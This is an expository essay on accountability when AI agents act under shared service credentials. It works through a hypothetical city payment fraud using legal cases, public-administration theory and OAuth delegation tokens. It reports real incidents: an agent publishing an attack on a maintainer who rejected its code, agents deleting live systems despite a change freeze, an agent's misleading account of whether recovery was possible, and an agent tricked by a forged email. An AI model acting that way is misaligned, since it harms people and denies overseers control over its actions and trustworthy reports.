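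UNCITRAL's older Model Law on Electronic Commerce, from 1996, comes closer to the problem of shared credentials. It sometimes lets a recipient treat a message as the apparent sender's even if someone else sent it without permission. This applies, for example, when that person's relationship with the apparent sender gave them access to the method it uses to identify its messages. If a member of the invoices team misused svc-pay to order goods, the seller could hold the city to the order unless the seller knew or should have known that the city had not sent it. The rule puts the loss on the organisation that let others use its credential, whether or not it was careless to do so.

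The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, is more cautious. It allows computer programs to make a contract with each other even if no person knew of or reviewed their actions. But an electronic record counts as a person's only if it was that person's act, which the official comments say includes the acts of the person's "electronic agent", meaning software used as a tool. Any evidence can be used to prove this, including evidence that a security procedure worked. The city could argue that use of the key proves little because too many others had it, although a judge might not sympathise with an organisation that had handed out the copies.

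A Canadian tribunal went further and found an organisation at fault for information its software gave. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death and was told that passengers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket. Another page of the website stated the opposite, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

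The tribunal rejected this, since the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it is a clear example of an organisation answering in its own right. The tribunal could find Air Canada negligent without identifying which employee or supplier had made the mistake, so it left open who deserved blame and whether any one person did.

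### Customers who share access

A different rule applies when a person lets someone else use their bank account. In the United States, Regulation E limits what consumers lose through unauthorised electronic transfers. For example, a customer who reports a stolen card within two business days of learning of the theft normally loses at most $50. But a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave the person making it a card, code or other means of access. The customer bears the loss from that person's transfers, even those that exceed the permission given, until the customer tells the bank that the person may no longer make them.

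Suppose a customer gives a relative a bank card and PIN to withdraw $100, and the relative withdraws $1,000. The relative is to blame, but the bank treats the whole $1,000 as the customer's loss. The customer can try to recover $900 from the relative. The rule makes sense for the bank, which cannot see what the two agreed. It does not apply if a thief obtained the card or code through fraud or robbery.

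Regulation E would not help the payments office, because it covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. It could matter a lot to someone who gives an AI agent their bank password. The regulation refers to a "person" who received the means of access, and defines a person as a human being or an organisation. So a bank might argue that the customer gave the password to the company that runs the agent, and must bear the loss when the agent overspends. That argument is weaker if the agent runs on the customer's own computer, though the bank could then say that the customer made the transfer with a tool.

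The position is even less clear when a forged email tricks the agent into sending money. The fraudster has caused the transfer without obtaining the password, so the exception for stolen access does not obviously apply. Neither does the rule about access that a customer hands over willingly, since the customer gave the fraudster nothing. The wording leaves room to argue about who "initiated" the transfer, and the answer could decide whether the bank or a blameless customer loses the money.

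## How bureaucracies keep officials answerable

A court can make an organisation pay for a loss without making anyone explain it. Public bodies also owe citizens explanations, and they have long had to explain decisions that many people made under shared titles. Scholars of public administration have studied how they do this and how the practice fails.

### An actor and a forum

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a superior, a court, an audit office or a parliament, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. All of these elements are required, so an official who may stay silent, or who can face no consequences for a bad explanation,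 is not accountable in Bovens's sense. The consequences can be informal, such as a damaged reputation, and need not come from the forum. For example, an ombudsman usually cannot punish an agency, but parliament can act on the ombudsman's report.

By this definition, publishing information is not accountability, because nobody has to read it or ask about it. The payments office could publish svc-pay's entire log and still have no one who must answer for the €48,000. Control is not accountability either. A limit on payment size might have reduced the loss, but it would not have made anyone explain it.

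In a parliamentary democracy, voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate it to ministers, who delegate it to civil servants. Each group explains its actions to the one that gave it power. A minister is therefore both a forum, questioning civil servants, and an actor, answering to parliament.

A chain of AI agents resembles a bureaucracy, but the refunds agent is poorly suited to both demanding explanations and giving them. It can ask the vendor's sub-agent where a bank account number came from, but it has no standing to demand an explanation from the vendor. It can generate an explanation of its own conduct, but it has no career or reputation to lose if the explanation is poor. The people around the agents therefore have to do the explaining. But the vendor's staff do not work for the city, so they may have no duty to explain anything unless the contract requires it.

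### Four ways to choose who answers

In a large organisation, the problem of many hands leaves a forum with what Bovens calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Bovens describes four strategies for choosing who must answer.

Under **corporate accountability**, the organisation answers as a single actor. Courts and auditors often choose this strategy because they can judge the outcome without working out which official did what. It would suit supplier 3317, since the city owes the money whoever changed the bank details. But the forum may never learn what went wrong. The city could pay the supplier, close the case and leave all three programs on svc-pay.

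Under **hierarchical accountability**, the person at the top answers to outsiders and then questions subordinates. This is the official procedure in most public organisations. Even without a log, the council would know at once to summon the head of the payments office. Bovens objects, as Thompson does, that the head's punishment may bear no relation to the head's fault. The internal questioning could also fail, because when the head asked both teams about the change of bank details, each could suggest that the other's agent had made it.

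**Collective accountability** lets the forum hold any member answerable for the whole organisation. It is quick, and it can suit a small body that decides things together, such as a cabinet. In a larger organisation it is usually unfair, because it treats a director who orders secret accounts and a statistician who only processes data as equally answerable. In the payments office, the invoices team would have to answer for a payment that its agent had nothing to do with. The threat might encourage the two teams to watch each other, but they could not do this with a log that does not distinguish their agents.

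Under **individual accountability**, each official answers for their own contribution. Bovens considers this the fairest strategy, and medical disciplinary tribunals use it when they compare one doctor's work with professional standards. The caseworker would answer for the request, the approver for the click and the engineer for the shared account. But this strategy needs the most evidence, and svc-pay's log provides very little.

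A forum can combine strategies. Bovens's moral objections to the hierarchical strategy arise mainly when the forum passes judgement, so the council could first ask the head for an explanation and then judge each person individually. The shared account would barely hinder the first step but could prevent the second.

### How an office outlasts its holders

Shared identities are older than computers. A city may have had a treasurer for centuries, with dozens of people acting under that title. The sociologist Max Weber explained how such offices work in a chapter on bureaucracy, reprinted in *Classical Sociological Theory and Foundations of American Sociology* (Hurst, 2019). Rules fix an office's duties and powers. Its staff keep written files, and its money is separate from the official's own. A citizen can appeal to a higher office. When an official leaves, another takes over.

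Weber (1922) argues in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* that people obey an official because of the legal order behind the office, and only within the office's powers. Talcott Parsons explains in his introduction to the book that outside those powers, officials are private individuals with no more authority than anyone else. A treasurer therefore acts for the city when signing a city cheque, but not when buying groceries. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics, emphasises that Weber's account is an "ideal type". This is a simplified model for comparing real organisations against, and no actual office has to match it.

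People can still find out who acted under a shared title. One explanation is that an office comes with two kinds of record. A register shows who held the office on a given date, and files show who signed each decision. Both are still in use. The Oregon Secretary of State's *AP 2010-0120 Weber, Katherine E*, an entry in the state's archive of appointments and oaths of office, carries an instruction to keep it forever. The appointee serves until a successor qualifies, which avoids a gap between holders. The Texas Administrative Code's *Records of Official Action* (2001) requires one state commission's official acts to be recorded in writing or another form, and prevents its members' informal remarks from binding it.

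An official seal poses much the same problem as a shared credential, because anyone who has it can make a document look genuine. *Administrative Office*, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations for a US postal commission, gives custody of the commission's seal to its Secretary. The Secretary or another authorised person must also sign or authenticate every order, so having the seal is not enough to issue one.

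Like an office, the account svc-pay belongs to the city and can outlast the engineer who issued it, but it lacks most of what keeps an office answerable.

| An office normally has | What svc-pay has |
|---|---|
| A register of its holders | At best, a list of the programs that received the key, without any copies |
| One holder at a time | Three programs at once |
| A signature on each decision | The account's name |
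| Powers that match its duties | Every permission that any of the three programs needs |
| A file that gives reasons | A line that gives the action and the time |

The missing signature matters most. If an office has one holder at a time and no deputies, the register and the date are enough to identify who acted. Once deputies can act for the office, the register gives several names, and only a signature can show which of them acted. Similarly, if an account has three simultaneous users, even a perfect register would leave an investigator with three candidates. A deputy who signs "for the Treasurer" records both the authority behind the act and the person who performed it, while the entry "svc-pay" records only the authority. Giving each agent its own account would remove the need for a signature, because the register would again be enough to identify who acted.

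However, a register and signatures are not enough to make an office answerable. A signature doesn't prove that the signer read the document, and the approver's click on 140 items is much like a signature on an unread page. A record can also be false, as it was in Britain's Post Office scandal. Even an accurate record doesn't make officials answerable unless a forum uses it to question them.

A signature can also identify someone who was only following orders. In Weber's *Politics as a Vocation*, an official's honour lies in carrying out a superior's order as conscientiously as if they agreed with it, even when they have objected and the superior has insisted. The political leader is personally responsible and cannot pass that responsibility to anyone else. This division works only if someone above the official accepts responsibility for the order. An AI agent also carries out instructions,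 but it may not object first as a good official would. In the payments office, nobody has clearly accepted responsibility for what the refunds agent does.

### Rule by nobody

In Weber's bureaucracy, a citizen can always appeal to a higher office, but the political theorist Hannah Arendt doubted in *Reflections on Violence* (1969) that this leaves anyone to hold responsible. She called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" and considered it the most tyrannical form of government, if tyranny means government that need not account for itself. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Bureaucratic Danger in Academia* (2022) explains the phrase as describing a society where thousands of people do their assigned duties and no one is ultimately responsible. Citizens under such rule have nobody to argue with or bring grievances to, which Arendt thought made violence more attractive to them.

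Arendt and Weber can both be right, because a citizen may have a right of appeal to a higher official who only checks whether the lower one followed the rules. But Arendt was describing a "fully developed" bureaucracy, and most real ones let some officials make exceptions.

The payments office partly fits Arendt's description. The caseworker was clearing a backlog, the approver was approving batches, and the engineer was keeping the programs running. If supplier 3317 called each of them, each could truthfully say that checking its bank details was not their job.

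But the council could order the head to give each agent its own account, and the head could do it. The supplier's difficulty is finding the people with power, which better records would make easier. Arendt's bureaucracy at least has a person at every desk who could refuse to go on, while the chain had only a sub-agent where the forged email arrived.

### When software makes the decisions

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how discretion moved from officials to the people who design their software. In one of its two cases, the Dutch system of student grants, officials once decided each grant personally. Their judgements could be arbitrary. A department head who saw a student arrive by car decided that the student could afford to pay for university, and a girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. But a particular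 official made each decision, and a senior official had to accept it by signing.

Computers arrived in the mid-1960s and at first stored information and printed officials' decisions. As they took over more of the work, the agency had to standardise its assessments. Bovens and Zouridis call the result a screen-level bureaucracy, in which officials fill in fixed forms and follow decision trees that leave them little choice. In a system-level bureaucracy, software makes nearly all the decisions, and system analysts and software designers become the key actors.

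Bovens and Zouridis credit this change with applying the law almost perfectly, and it protects students from an official's opinion of their car. But it raises the new question of who checks the designers. The older safeguards, such as a superior's signature, a lawyer's review or an appeal to a court, usually concern one decision about one person. A designer's choice can affect thousands of people without the designer signing a decision about any of them.

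Designers' choices mattered in the payments office too. The engineer let svc-pay both change bank details and make payments, and the vendor decided how its sub-agent would treat emails. These choices probably did more to cause the loss than the approver's click.

The comparison fails because the grants software applied rules that somebody had written and an auditor could read. A user who gives an AI agent a goal, by contrast, also gives it room to decide how to pursue that goal, as Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy*. Presumably no designer at the vendor decided that a forged email should count as proof of a new bank account. The sub-agent made that decision in a single case, much as the old grants officials decided cases, but no official exercised the discretion. An auditor would therefore have to examine the agent's individual decisions as well as its design. That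 is a lot of work, because agents act quickly and across many systems, so a small mistake can spread before anyone notices it.

### Accountability sinks

In *The Unaccountability Machine*, the economist Dan Davies calls an arrangement that absorbs complaints without letting them affect the decision an "accountability sink". A review in Today in the Markets recounts one of his examples, in which an airline overbooks a flight and removes the passengers with the fewest air miles. They can complain to the flight attendant, who did not make the policy and cannot change it. The attendant's manager cannot help either, and the chief executive can reply that it is company policy.

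Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes Davies's view that an accountability sink has to stop the reactions of people affected by a decision from reaching the system that made it. Suppose supplier 3317 calls about its missing €48,000 and reaches a clerk whose screen shows the invoice as paid. If the clerk can neither reopen the invoice nor refer the call to someone who can, the office has a sink, and it may not discover the fraud until the supplier goes to court.

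Davies also proposes a "fundamental law of accountability" that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. This explains why it is pointless to shout at the flight attendant. It would also excuse the caseworker from answering for a change of bank details that they could not stop. But the law excuses too much when managers arrange to have no power. An executive who writes a rigid policy and forbids exceptions may be unable to change a particular decision, yet should still answer for the policy. Second-order responsibility covers this case, because the executive created the situation in which nobody could answer.

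In a later post, *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, Davies writes that managers create some accountability sinks to protect themselves, while others arise because organisations make decisions on a large scale. Davies also warns that investigators' conclusions depend on how widely they look. They can trace the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* to a contractor that discounted warnings about its rubber seals, to poor communication with NASA, to a change in launch policy or to pressure on NASA's budget, and all four explanations can be true. An inquiry into the payment could likewise stop at the approver's click, at the shared account or at the council's demand for shorter backlogs, and whoever sets its terms will influence who gets the blame.

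An agent chain can work as a sink if the clerk's only answer is that "the system" made the change. The airline's policy, by contrast, has an author who could rewrite it. In a New Books Network interview about *The Unaccountability Machine*, Davies says that a system has no incentives but has "consistent patterns of response to stimuli". An AI agent's responses may be less consistent, so a complaint that reaches the right person may not show them what to correct. They can still withdraw a permission or require a telephone call, which may be enough.

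A person can also serve as a sink. Willison (2026) quotes the software engineer Kyle Kingsbury's prediction that companies will employ "meat shields", people accountable for the AI systems they supervise. Kingsbury thinks a company may want a subcontractor to blame when the whole system misbehaves. The approver could easily end up in this position. By Davies's law, an approver who cannot check 140 items is accountable only for what they could have done, such as refusing the batch or reporting that it was too large. The same test applies to the named senior managers whom some regulators hold answerable for parts of a company.

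### Too many forums

Adding forums does not always make an organisation more answerable. Bovens calls the difficulty of answering to several at once "the problem of many eyes". Public bodies answer to at least five kinds of forum: political, legal, administrative, professional and social. Each requires different information and judges conduct by its own standard.

After the fraud, the council might ask the payments office why the backlog is still so long, while the city's auditor asks why the office does not check every change by telephone. A court would ask whether the payment was lawful, and suppliers would want their money on time. Engineers might have to answer to a professional body for issuing a shared key. The office could satisfy the auditor by adding approvals, but if the council allowed no extra time for them, approvers would have even more reason to approve changes without reading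 them.

Bovens calls a harmful accumulation of such demands an accountability excess. Strict democratic control can make managers obsessed with rules, and strict anti-corruption procedures can make an organisation worse at learning from its mistakes. A chain across several companies adds more forums. The vendor may have to answer to regulators and to hundreds of customers, each with its own questions. It could send them all the same standard statement without explaining anything about supplier 3317.

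Forums can reduce the burden by dividing the work. In *Analysing and Assessing Public Accountability*, Bovens (2006) gives the example of an audit office or ombudsman gathering the facts, a parliament debating them and a minister imposing the consequences. In the city, the auditor could investigate the payment once, the council could judge the findings and the head of the office could carry out the changes. The head's own conduct would need a different arrangement, since the head should not decide their own consequences.

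## When the record names the wrong person or nobody

A council or an auditor can question only the people it can identify, and it usually identifies them from records. This can go wrong in three ways. The record may lead to nobody. For example, svc-pay's log leaves three programs and an unknown number of key-holders under equal suspicion. The record may also lead to the wrong actor. If the office had listed svc-pay as the invoices team's account, the same log line would have pointed to people whose agent did nothing. Or the record may lead to the right actor, but one who had little control over what happened, such as an approver who accepted the batch but had no time to check 140 items. This last failure is the hardest to notice because every entry in the record can be true.

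### An agent with no known operator

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an AI agent that went by the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small code change through the account crabby-rathbun on GitHub, where the project is developed. Shambaugh rejected it because matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions and had set this task aside for beginners. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him and linked to it under the rejected change. The programmer Willison (2026) looked at the account and concluded that the agent was running on OpenClaw, software that lets an agent work with little supervision.

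GitHub's records showed which account proposed the change and posted the link, but not who had set up the agent. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh complained of "zero traceability" and argued that hiring, journalism and law all assume that people can trace an action to an individual.

Someone claiming to be the operator later came forward anonymously and, according to a further post by Shambaugh, called the project a social experiment. The agent had its own accounts and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator described sending it messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. In one line of the statement, the operator literally says they told the agent how to respond, but the context suggests they left out a "not",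 and nobody can compel an anonymous author to clarify.

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that there was no autonomous agent and a person wrote the post or prompted it by hand. Evidence for the first includes 59 hours of continuous activity and long posts that appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them. But the messages between operator and agent are not public, and the operator has an obvious motive for playing down their part.

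It is also unclear who wrote the agent's instructions. An OpenClaw agent follows a soul document, a text file that describes its personality and that the agent can rewrite. MJ Rathbun's included the line "Don't stand down", and the operator did not know when it was added.

These uncertainties matter for blame, because the operator was malicious if they ordered the attack but careless if they let the agent rewrite its own instructions and stopped paying attention. They matter less for answerability, because either way the operator ran the agent, heard from it that people objected to the post, and kept it running for six more days. In Veluwenkamp's terms, this is an epistemic gap, since a responsible person probably exists but is hiding. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but chose not to publish them, to avoid a witch hunt. The city is better placed than Shambaugh was, because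 it can at least call in both teams and the engineer, and has only a few programs to tell apart.

### How Horizon pointed to the branch

Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the same affair using quotations it falsely attributed to Shambaugh, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them. A reader could correct that error by checking the blog, but the people whom Britain's Post Office accused on the evidence of its Horizon computer system had no such easy check.

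Horizon handled sales and accounts in the Post Office's branches, many of which subpostmasters ran under contract. In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, the High Court judge Fraser (2019) says that a branch balanced its accounts every four or five weeks by comparing the cash and stock on the premises with the amounts Horizon had calculated from the recorded transactions. If there was less cash than the calculated amount, the branch had a shortfall.

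A shortfall could result from theft, a mistake at the counter, a software fault, or a change to the data by someone outside the branch. In court, the Post Office maintained that Horizon was very unlikely to be the cause, and blamed the claimants' carelessness, fault or criminality. The Post Office depended on Horizon for an accurate record of everything subpostmasters and their staff did, as the Post Office Scandal Project's *Conduct of the Bates Litigation* (2021) explains.

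Fujitsu, the Post Office's supplier, operated Horizon. The court therefore had to decide whether either company could insert, edit or delete a branch's transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and whether the system restricted and logged such changes. According to a Post Office paper for a subcommittee of its board, the court found that Fujitsu had wide powers to edit branch data remotely, under controls the court called "inadequate", and that the Post Office could add transactions only from inside a branch. The court also found that the first version of Horizon, which branches used until 2010, was "not robust", and that there was a material risk that bugs in that version and its successor had caused shortfalls.

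A remote change recorded under the branch's identity looks like the subpostmaster's own work. If it is recorded under the supplier's identity, the entry is accurate, but it helps only a subpostmaster who can see it and knows what it means. The Post Office could also accuse someone from the shortfall alone, whatever identity was attached to the entries. It could reason that because money was missing from a branch's accounts and the branch's staff were the people who used those accounts, one of them had lost or taken it. An account with a single holder normally permits this inference, but here it was unsound because Fujitsu could also change the accounts and the software could go wrong without anyone touching them.

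If a bug caused the shortfall, there was no culprit and perhaps no missing money. Even a log that identified every user perfectly would not have corrected the mistake of assuming that a person must have caused the loss.

In *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (Holroyde, 2021), the Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of 42 people convicted of dishonesty after the Post Office or its predecessors had prosecuted them. The court quashed 39 of the convictions. The Post Office was both the accuser and the customer for whom the disputed system ran. Fujitsu charged it for retrieving audit data, the more detailed records behind the accounts, and one question before the High Court was whether these charges had discouraged the Post Office from requesting the data.

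The law made it harder for defendants to challenge the record. Until 2000, prosecutors in England who relied on computer output had to show that the machine was working properly. After that, courts presumed it was unless someone gave them a reason to doubt it. A subpostmaster needed information from inside Horizon to give them a reason, and the prosecutor and its supplier controlled access to it.

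Alan Bates, who later led the group of 555 claimants in the High Court, had tried to investigate a discrepancy when it arose. He told Computer Weekly that he had traced most of it to duplicated entries, but about £1,000 remained unexplained. The Post Office did not reply to his requests for advice, and he raised the matter with five area managers in three years. He also asked for access to check the underlying data and refused to reset the balance to zero, because that would have meant accepting Horizon's figures. An ordinary subpostmaster could therefore suspect the record was wrong but be unable to disprove it. Supplier 3317 would have a similar difficulty if the city's system wrongly showed its invoice as paid, although it could produce its own bank statements.

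### Borrowed passwords in hospitals

False attributions also arise when colleagues share passwords for ordinary, well-meant reasons. Hassidim, Korach and colleagues (2017), in *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*, asked Hebrew-speaking medical staff and students whether a colleague had ever given them a password. They asked about receiving passwords rather than lending them because people might admit to it more readily. Of 299 respondents, 220 (73.6 per cent) said yes. The 171 who gave a number had received 4.75 on average. All 45 residents had received at least one, compared with 38 of 66 nurses.

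Asked why they used someone else's account, 77 per cent of students said they had none of their own although they needed the system to do their work, against 28 per cent of working staff. Sixty-nine per cent of interns said their own account did not let them do their duties, against 24 per cent of everyone else. Students may change departments every week, and registration is slow. Hassidim and colleagues suggest that nurses borrow less because hospitals define their duties more narrowly, so the right permissions are easier to set. If so, AI agents are more like junior doctors than nurses, because nobody can fully predict what they will need to do.

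The exact rate is less reliable. Hassidim et al. shared the survey with colleagues and on Facebook, and estimate that about 2,500 people saw it, so roughly one in eight responded. People interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond, and a senior doctor may have been recalling something that happened years earlier as an intern. The survey shows only that many of these staff could have acted under a colleague's name. It did not measure how many entries in patients' records carry the wrong name.

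*Reconciling security and care in digital medicine* recounts a study of two small Swedish hospitals, where Hedström and colleagues found a password written on the wall of a consultation room. Staff left the patient registration system logged in all day, and everyone used it. The system's log would attribute everyone's actions to whoever had logged in first. This is worse than identifying nobody, because an investigator might believe the log.

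In *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, most of the hospital staff interviewed denied sharing logins, but five members of the support team said that it happened. One physician imagined a colleague who is asked by phone whether a patient may have a medicine and answers, "Just fix it, I'm busy". If a nurse then used the physician's login to order the drug, the record would wrongly show that the physician had placed the order, though the physician had partly authorised it. The physician's answer is much like the caseworker's request to clear a backlog, since each leaves someone or something else to decide what the instruction covers.

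Staff who share passwords are still partly to blame. A support worker pointed out that a patient could die if someone without the necessary knowledge ordered a drug the patient was allergic to. But when an employer gives people work without the access they need, the employer shares responsibility for the false record. Stricter identity checks may not help. Hassidim and colleagues warn that staff could leave smart cards out for one another, as they do with passwords, or go back to paper.

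### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where the nearest human takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, the person who takes the blame protects the system and the organisation behind it. An accountability sink, by contrast, leaves people with nobody to blame. Whether a case fits Elish's idea depends on who took the blame and how much control they had. Who decided how much control they would have also matters, since a person who chose to give it up has a weaker excuse.

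The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report on an interruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The newspaper had spoken to four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system that customers used. The agent chose to delete and recreate the system's environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A spokesperson confirmed the interruption to Reuters in February 2026 but said it affected a single cost-management service.

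Amazon blames "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and denies that AI was the cause. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected" (a role is a set of permissions that a user takes on). Amazon also says that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and that no customers contacted the company about it.

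Amazon is right that a person with that role could have done the same damage. But a role determines only what its user can delete, and if the Financial Times's report is accurate, Kiro chose deletion as the solution. Either a narrower role or a different choice by the agent would have prevented the interruption, so both were causes by Thompson's test.

The phrase "user error" also leaves it unclear whose error it was. Someone other than the engineer who used the role may have given it its permissions. According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them, with the same permissions, and the engineers did not need a second person's approval, as they normally would for such changes. If so, the engineer was working within arrangements other people had made.

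However, Amazon also says that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts unless a user configures it differently. An engineer who switched that off, or who read the proposal and approved it, had considerable control. Amazon's statement does not establish whether either happened, and an ordinary log might not show it. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, notes that agents' execution logs record effects, such as API calls, but not why they were allowed. Even if a log does record an approval, the engineer may have given it as a formality.

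The engineer therefore fits Elish's description only in part. Amazon blamed a user, not the product, but did not publicly name the engineer. It also changed its own procedures, including by requiring peer review for access to live systems. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with simple user error. The new rule suggests that the fault was not one engineer's alone, but it does not prove that the AI was at fault, because a second reviewer would catch human mistakes too.

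Employees also told the Financial Times that another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, had been involved in a second incident, and a senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim of a second event affecting AWS is entirely false.

In March 2026 a similar dispute arose over Amazon's shopping website, which had four serious incidents in a week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that one involved inaccurate advice that an AI agent had drawn from an old internal wiki. As with the forged email in the payments office, the agent took in bad information well before any damage was visible. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its cause was a user error by an engineering team, which Amazon's systems had allowed to spread too far. Internal documents had at first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as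 a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting about them (Fortune, 2026). The removal may have been a correction or an attempt to protect the tools. Either way, an investigator with only the final version would not know that colleagues had once suspected AI.

### A confession from an agent

A better-documented incident shows that the nearest human does not always take the blame. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, whose tools let people build software by describing what they want. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, named after Lemkin's company, dates the incident to 18 July.

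There was little doubt here about which program had acted, but it was hard to learn anything reliable from it. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it confessed that it had run commands without permission, had "panicked", and had caused "a catastrophic failure on my part", Fortune (2025) reports. A language model can generate a plausible motive without any record of what led to its action, so the confession may not explain why the agent acted. Its answers were certainly unreliable about recovery. It told Lemkin that restoring the database would not work, but Lemkin then recovered the data manually. According to The Stack, Replit's own documentation described a rollback that covered database changes.

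The payments office therefore cannot fill the gap in its log by asking the agents. If the refunds agent wrote that it had changed supplier 3317's bank details by mistake, the statement would be a reason to look for evidence, as would a denial from the invoices agent. Lemkin told Fortune that the right response next time would be to challenge what the agent said.

Some of the blame did fall on Lemkin. The Stack's headline was about a "vibe coding" chief executive deleting a production database, which attributed the deletion to the user. (Vibe coding means letting an AI model write most of a program from instructions in ordinary language.) Lemkin had chosen to use an experimental tool on live data, but had also told it to change nothing and had no reliable way to enforce that. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, said it should never have been possible, and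 announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Masad did not use Lemkin's instruction or choice of tool as an excuse. Lemkin did not become a crumple zone because Replit accepted the fault, but a less willing company could have used the same facts to blame a careless customer.

### Who fits the description

Of all these people, the subpostmasters fit Elish's description best. They were the humans closest to the accounts, they could neither inspect nor correct the system that produced the figures, and their prosecutions protected Horizon's reputation for years. Their case is also worse than that of the usual operator in a crumple zone, who took part in a real accident, because some subpostmasters may have taken the blame for losses that existed only in the software.

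MJ Rathbun's operator is close to the opposite. The operator could have read the post before it went out or shut the agent down afterwards, and had little control only because they chose not to exercise any. They also escaped most of the blame by staying anonymous, while the harm fell on Shambaugh. Lacking control when the harm occurs does not excuse such an operator, just as it does not excuse the drunk driver.

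The approver in the payments office is somewhere in between. If the head set the batch sizes and the time allowed for each batch, and the screen did not flag changes of bank, blaming the approver would protect the people who designed the task. Amazon's new peer reviewers could end up in the same position if they see only a request from a trusted colleague and not the agent's planned actions.

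## Delegation and impersonation in access tokens

When the refunds agent changed supplier 3317's bank details, its request identified only svc-pay. With a suitable token, a request can instead identify both the agent and the person it works for. The main standard for issuing such tokens is RFC 8693, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues. It extends OAuth, the system behind the screens that ask a user to let one app read data held by another.

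### Exchanging one token for another

Many access tokens are short signed documents made up of labelled statements called claims. The subject claim, *sub*, identifies the party the token is about. The audience claim, *aud*, identifies the system that should accept the token, and *scope* lists what the token's holder may do there. The signature lets the receiving system detect tampering.

A program called an authorisation server issues the tokens. In the payments office, an exchange could work like this:

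1. The caseworker logs in, and the server issues a token with the caseworker as its subject.
2. The refunds agent sends the server this "subject token", together with an "actor token" that proves the agent's own identity.
3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether the agent may act for the caseworker. The caseworker's token can include a *may_act* claim, which identifies the agent as eligible to do so.
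4. The server issues a new token, and the agent presents it to the payments system.

The actor token is optional, but if the agent sends only the caseworker's token, the new token cannot express delegation and the agent will impersonate the caseworker. As Jones and colleagues define impersonation, the agent has all the caseworker's rights within set limits, and the payments system cannot tell the two apart. Under delegation, the agent keeps a separate identity and openly represents the caseworker. Sending both tokens does not guarantee delegation, because the server's policy determines what the new token contains.

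### Two tokens for one payment

Under impersonation, the refunds agent's token might contain these claims:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.city.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.city.example",
  "exp": 1780322700,
  "scope": "change-bank-details pay",
  "sub": "caseworker@city.example"
}
```

Here *iss* is the server that issued the token and *exp* is its expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970. Under delegation, the token has an additional actor claim, *act*:

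```
{
  "iss": "https://login.city.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.city.example",
  "exp": 1780322700,
  "scope": "change-bank-details pay",
  "sub": "caseworker@city.example",
  "act": { "sub": "refunds-agent@city.example" }
}
```

If the payments system recorded these identities, an investigator could draw different conclusions from each.

| Credential | Identity the payments system receives | What an investigator can conclude |
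|---|---|---|
| svc-pay's key | svc-pay | Someone or something with the key made the change |
| Impersonation token | Caseworker | The caseworker, or something acting as the caseworker, made the change |
| Delegation token | Caseworker and refunds agent | The refunds agent made the change while acting for the caseworker |

The impersonation token could do more damage than the shared key because it makes the agent's actions look like the caseworker's, much as a doctor can be blamed for what someone else did with a borrowed hospital password. The authorisation server may have its own record that the agent requested the token, but the investigator would have to know to look for it.

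The delegation token shows that neither the invoices agent nor the nightly script made the change, provided nobody stole the token or the refunds agent's credentials. It does not prove that the caseworker wanted this change, because its scope permits changes to bank details in general and it contains nothing about the request to clear a backlog. It also omits the approver, whose click was not part of the token exchange.

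### Chains of actors

Suppose the vendor's sub-agent needs to search the city's own list of suppliers. It can exchange the refunds agent's token for a new one in which one actor claim sits inside another:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.city.example",
  "aud": "https://suppliers.city.example",
  "exp": 1780322700,
  "scope": "read-suppliers",
  "sub": "caseworker@city.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "lookup-agent@vendor.example",
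    "act": { "sub": "refunds-agent@city.example" }
  }
}
```

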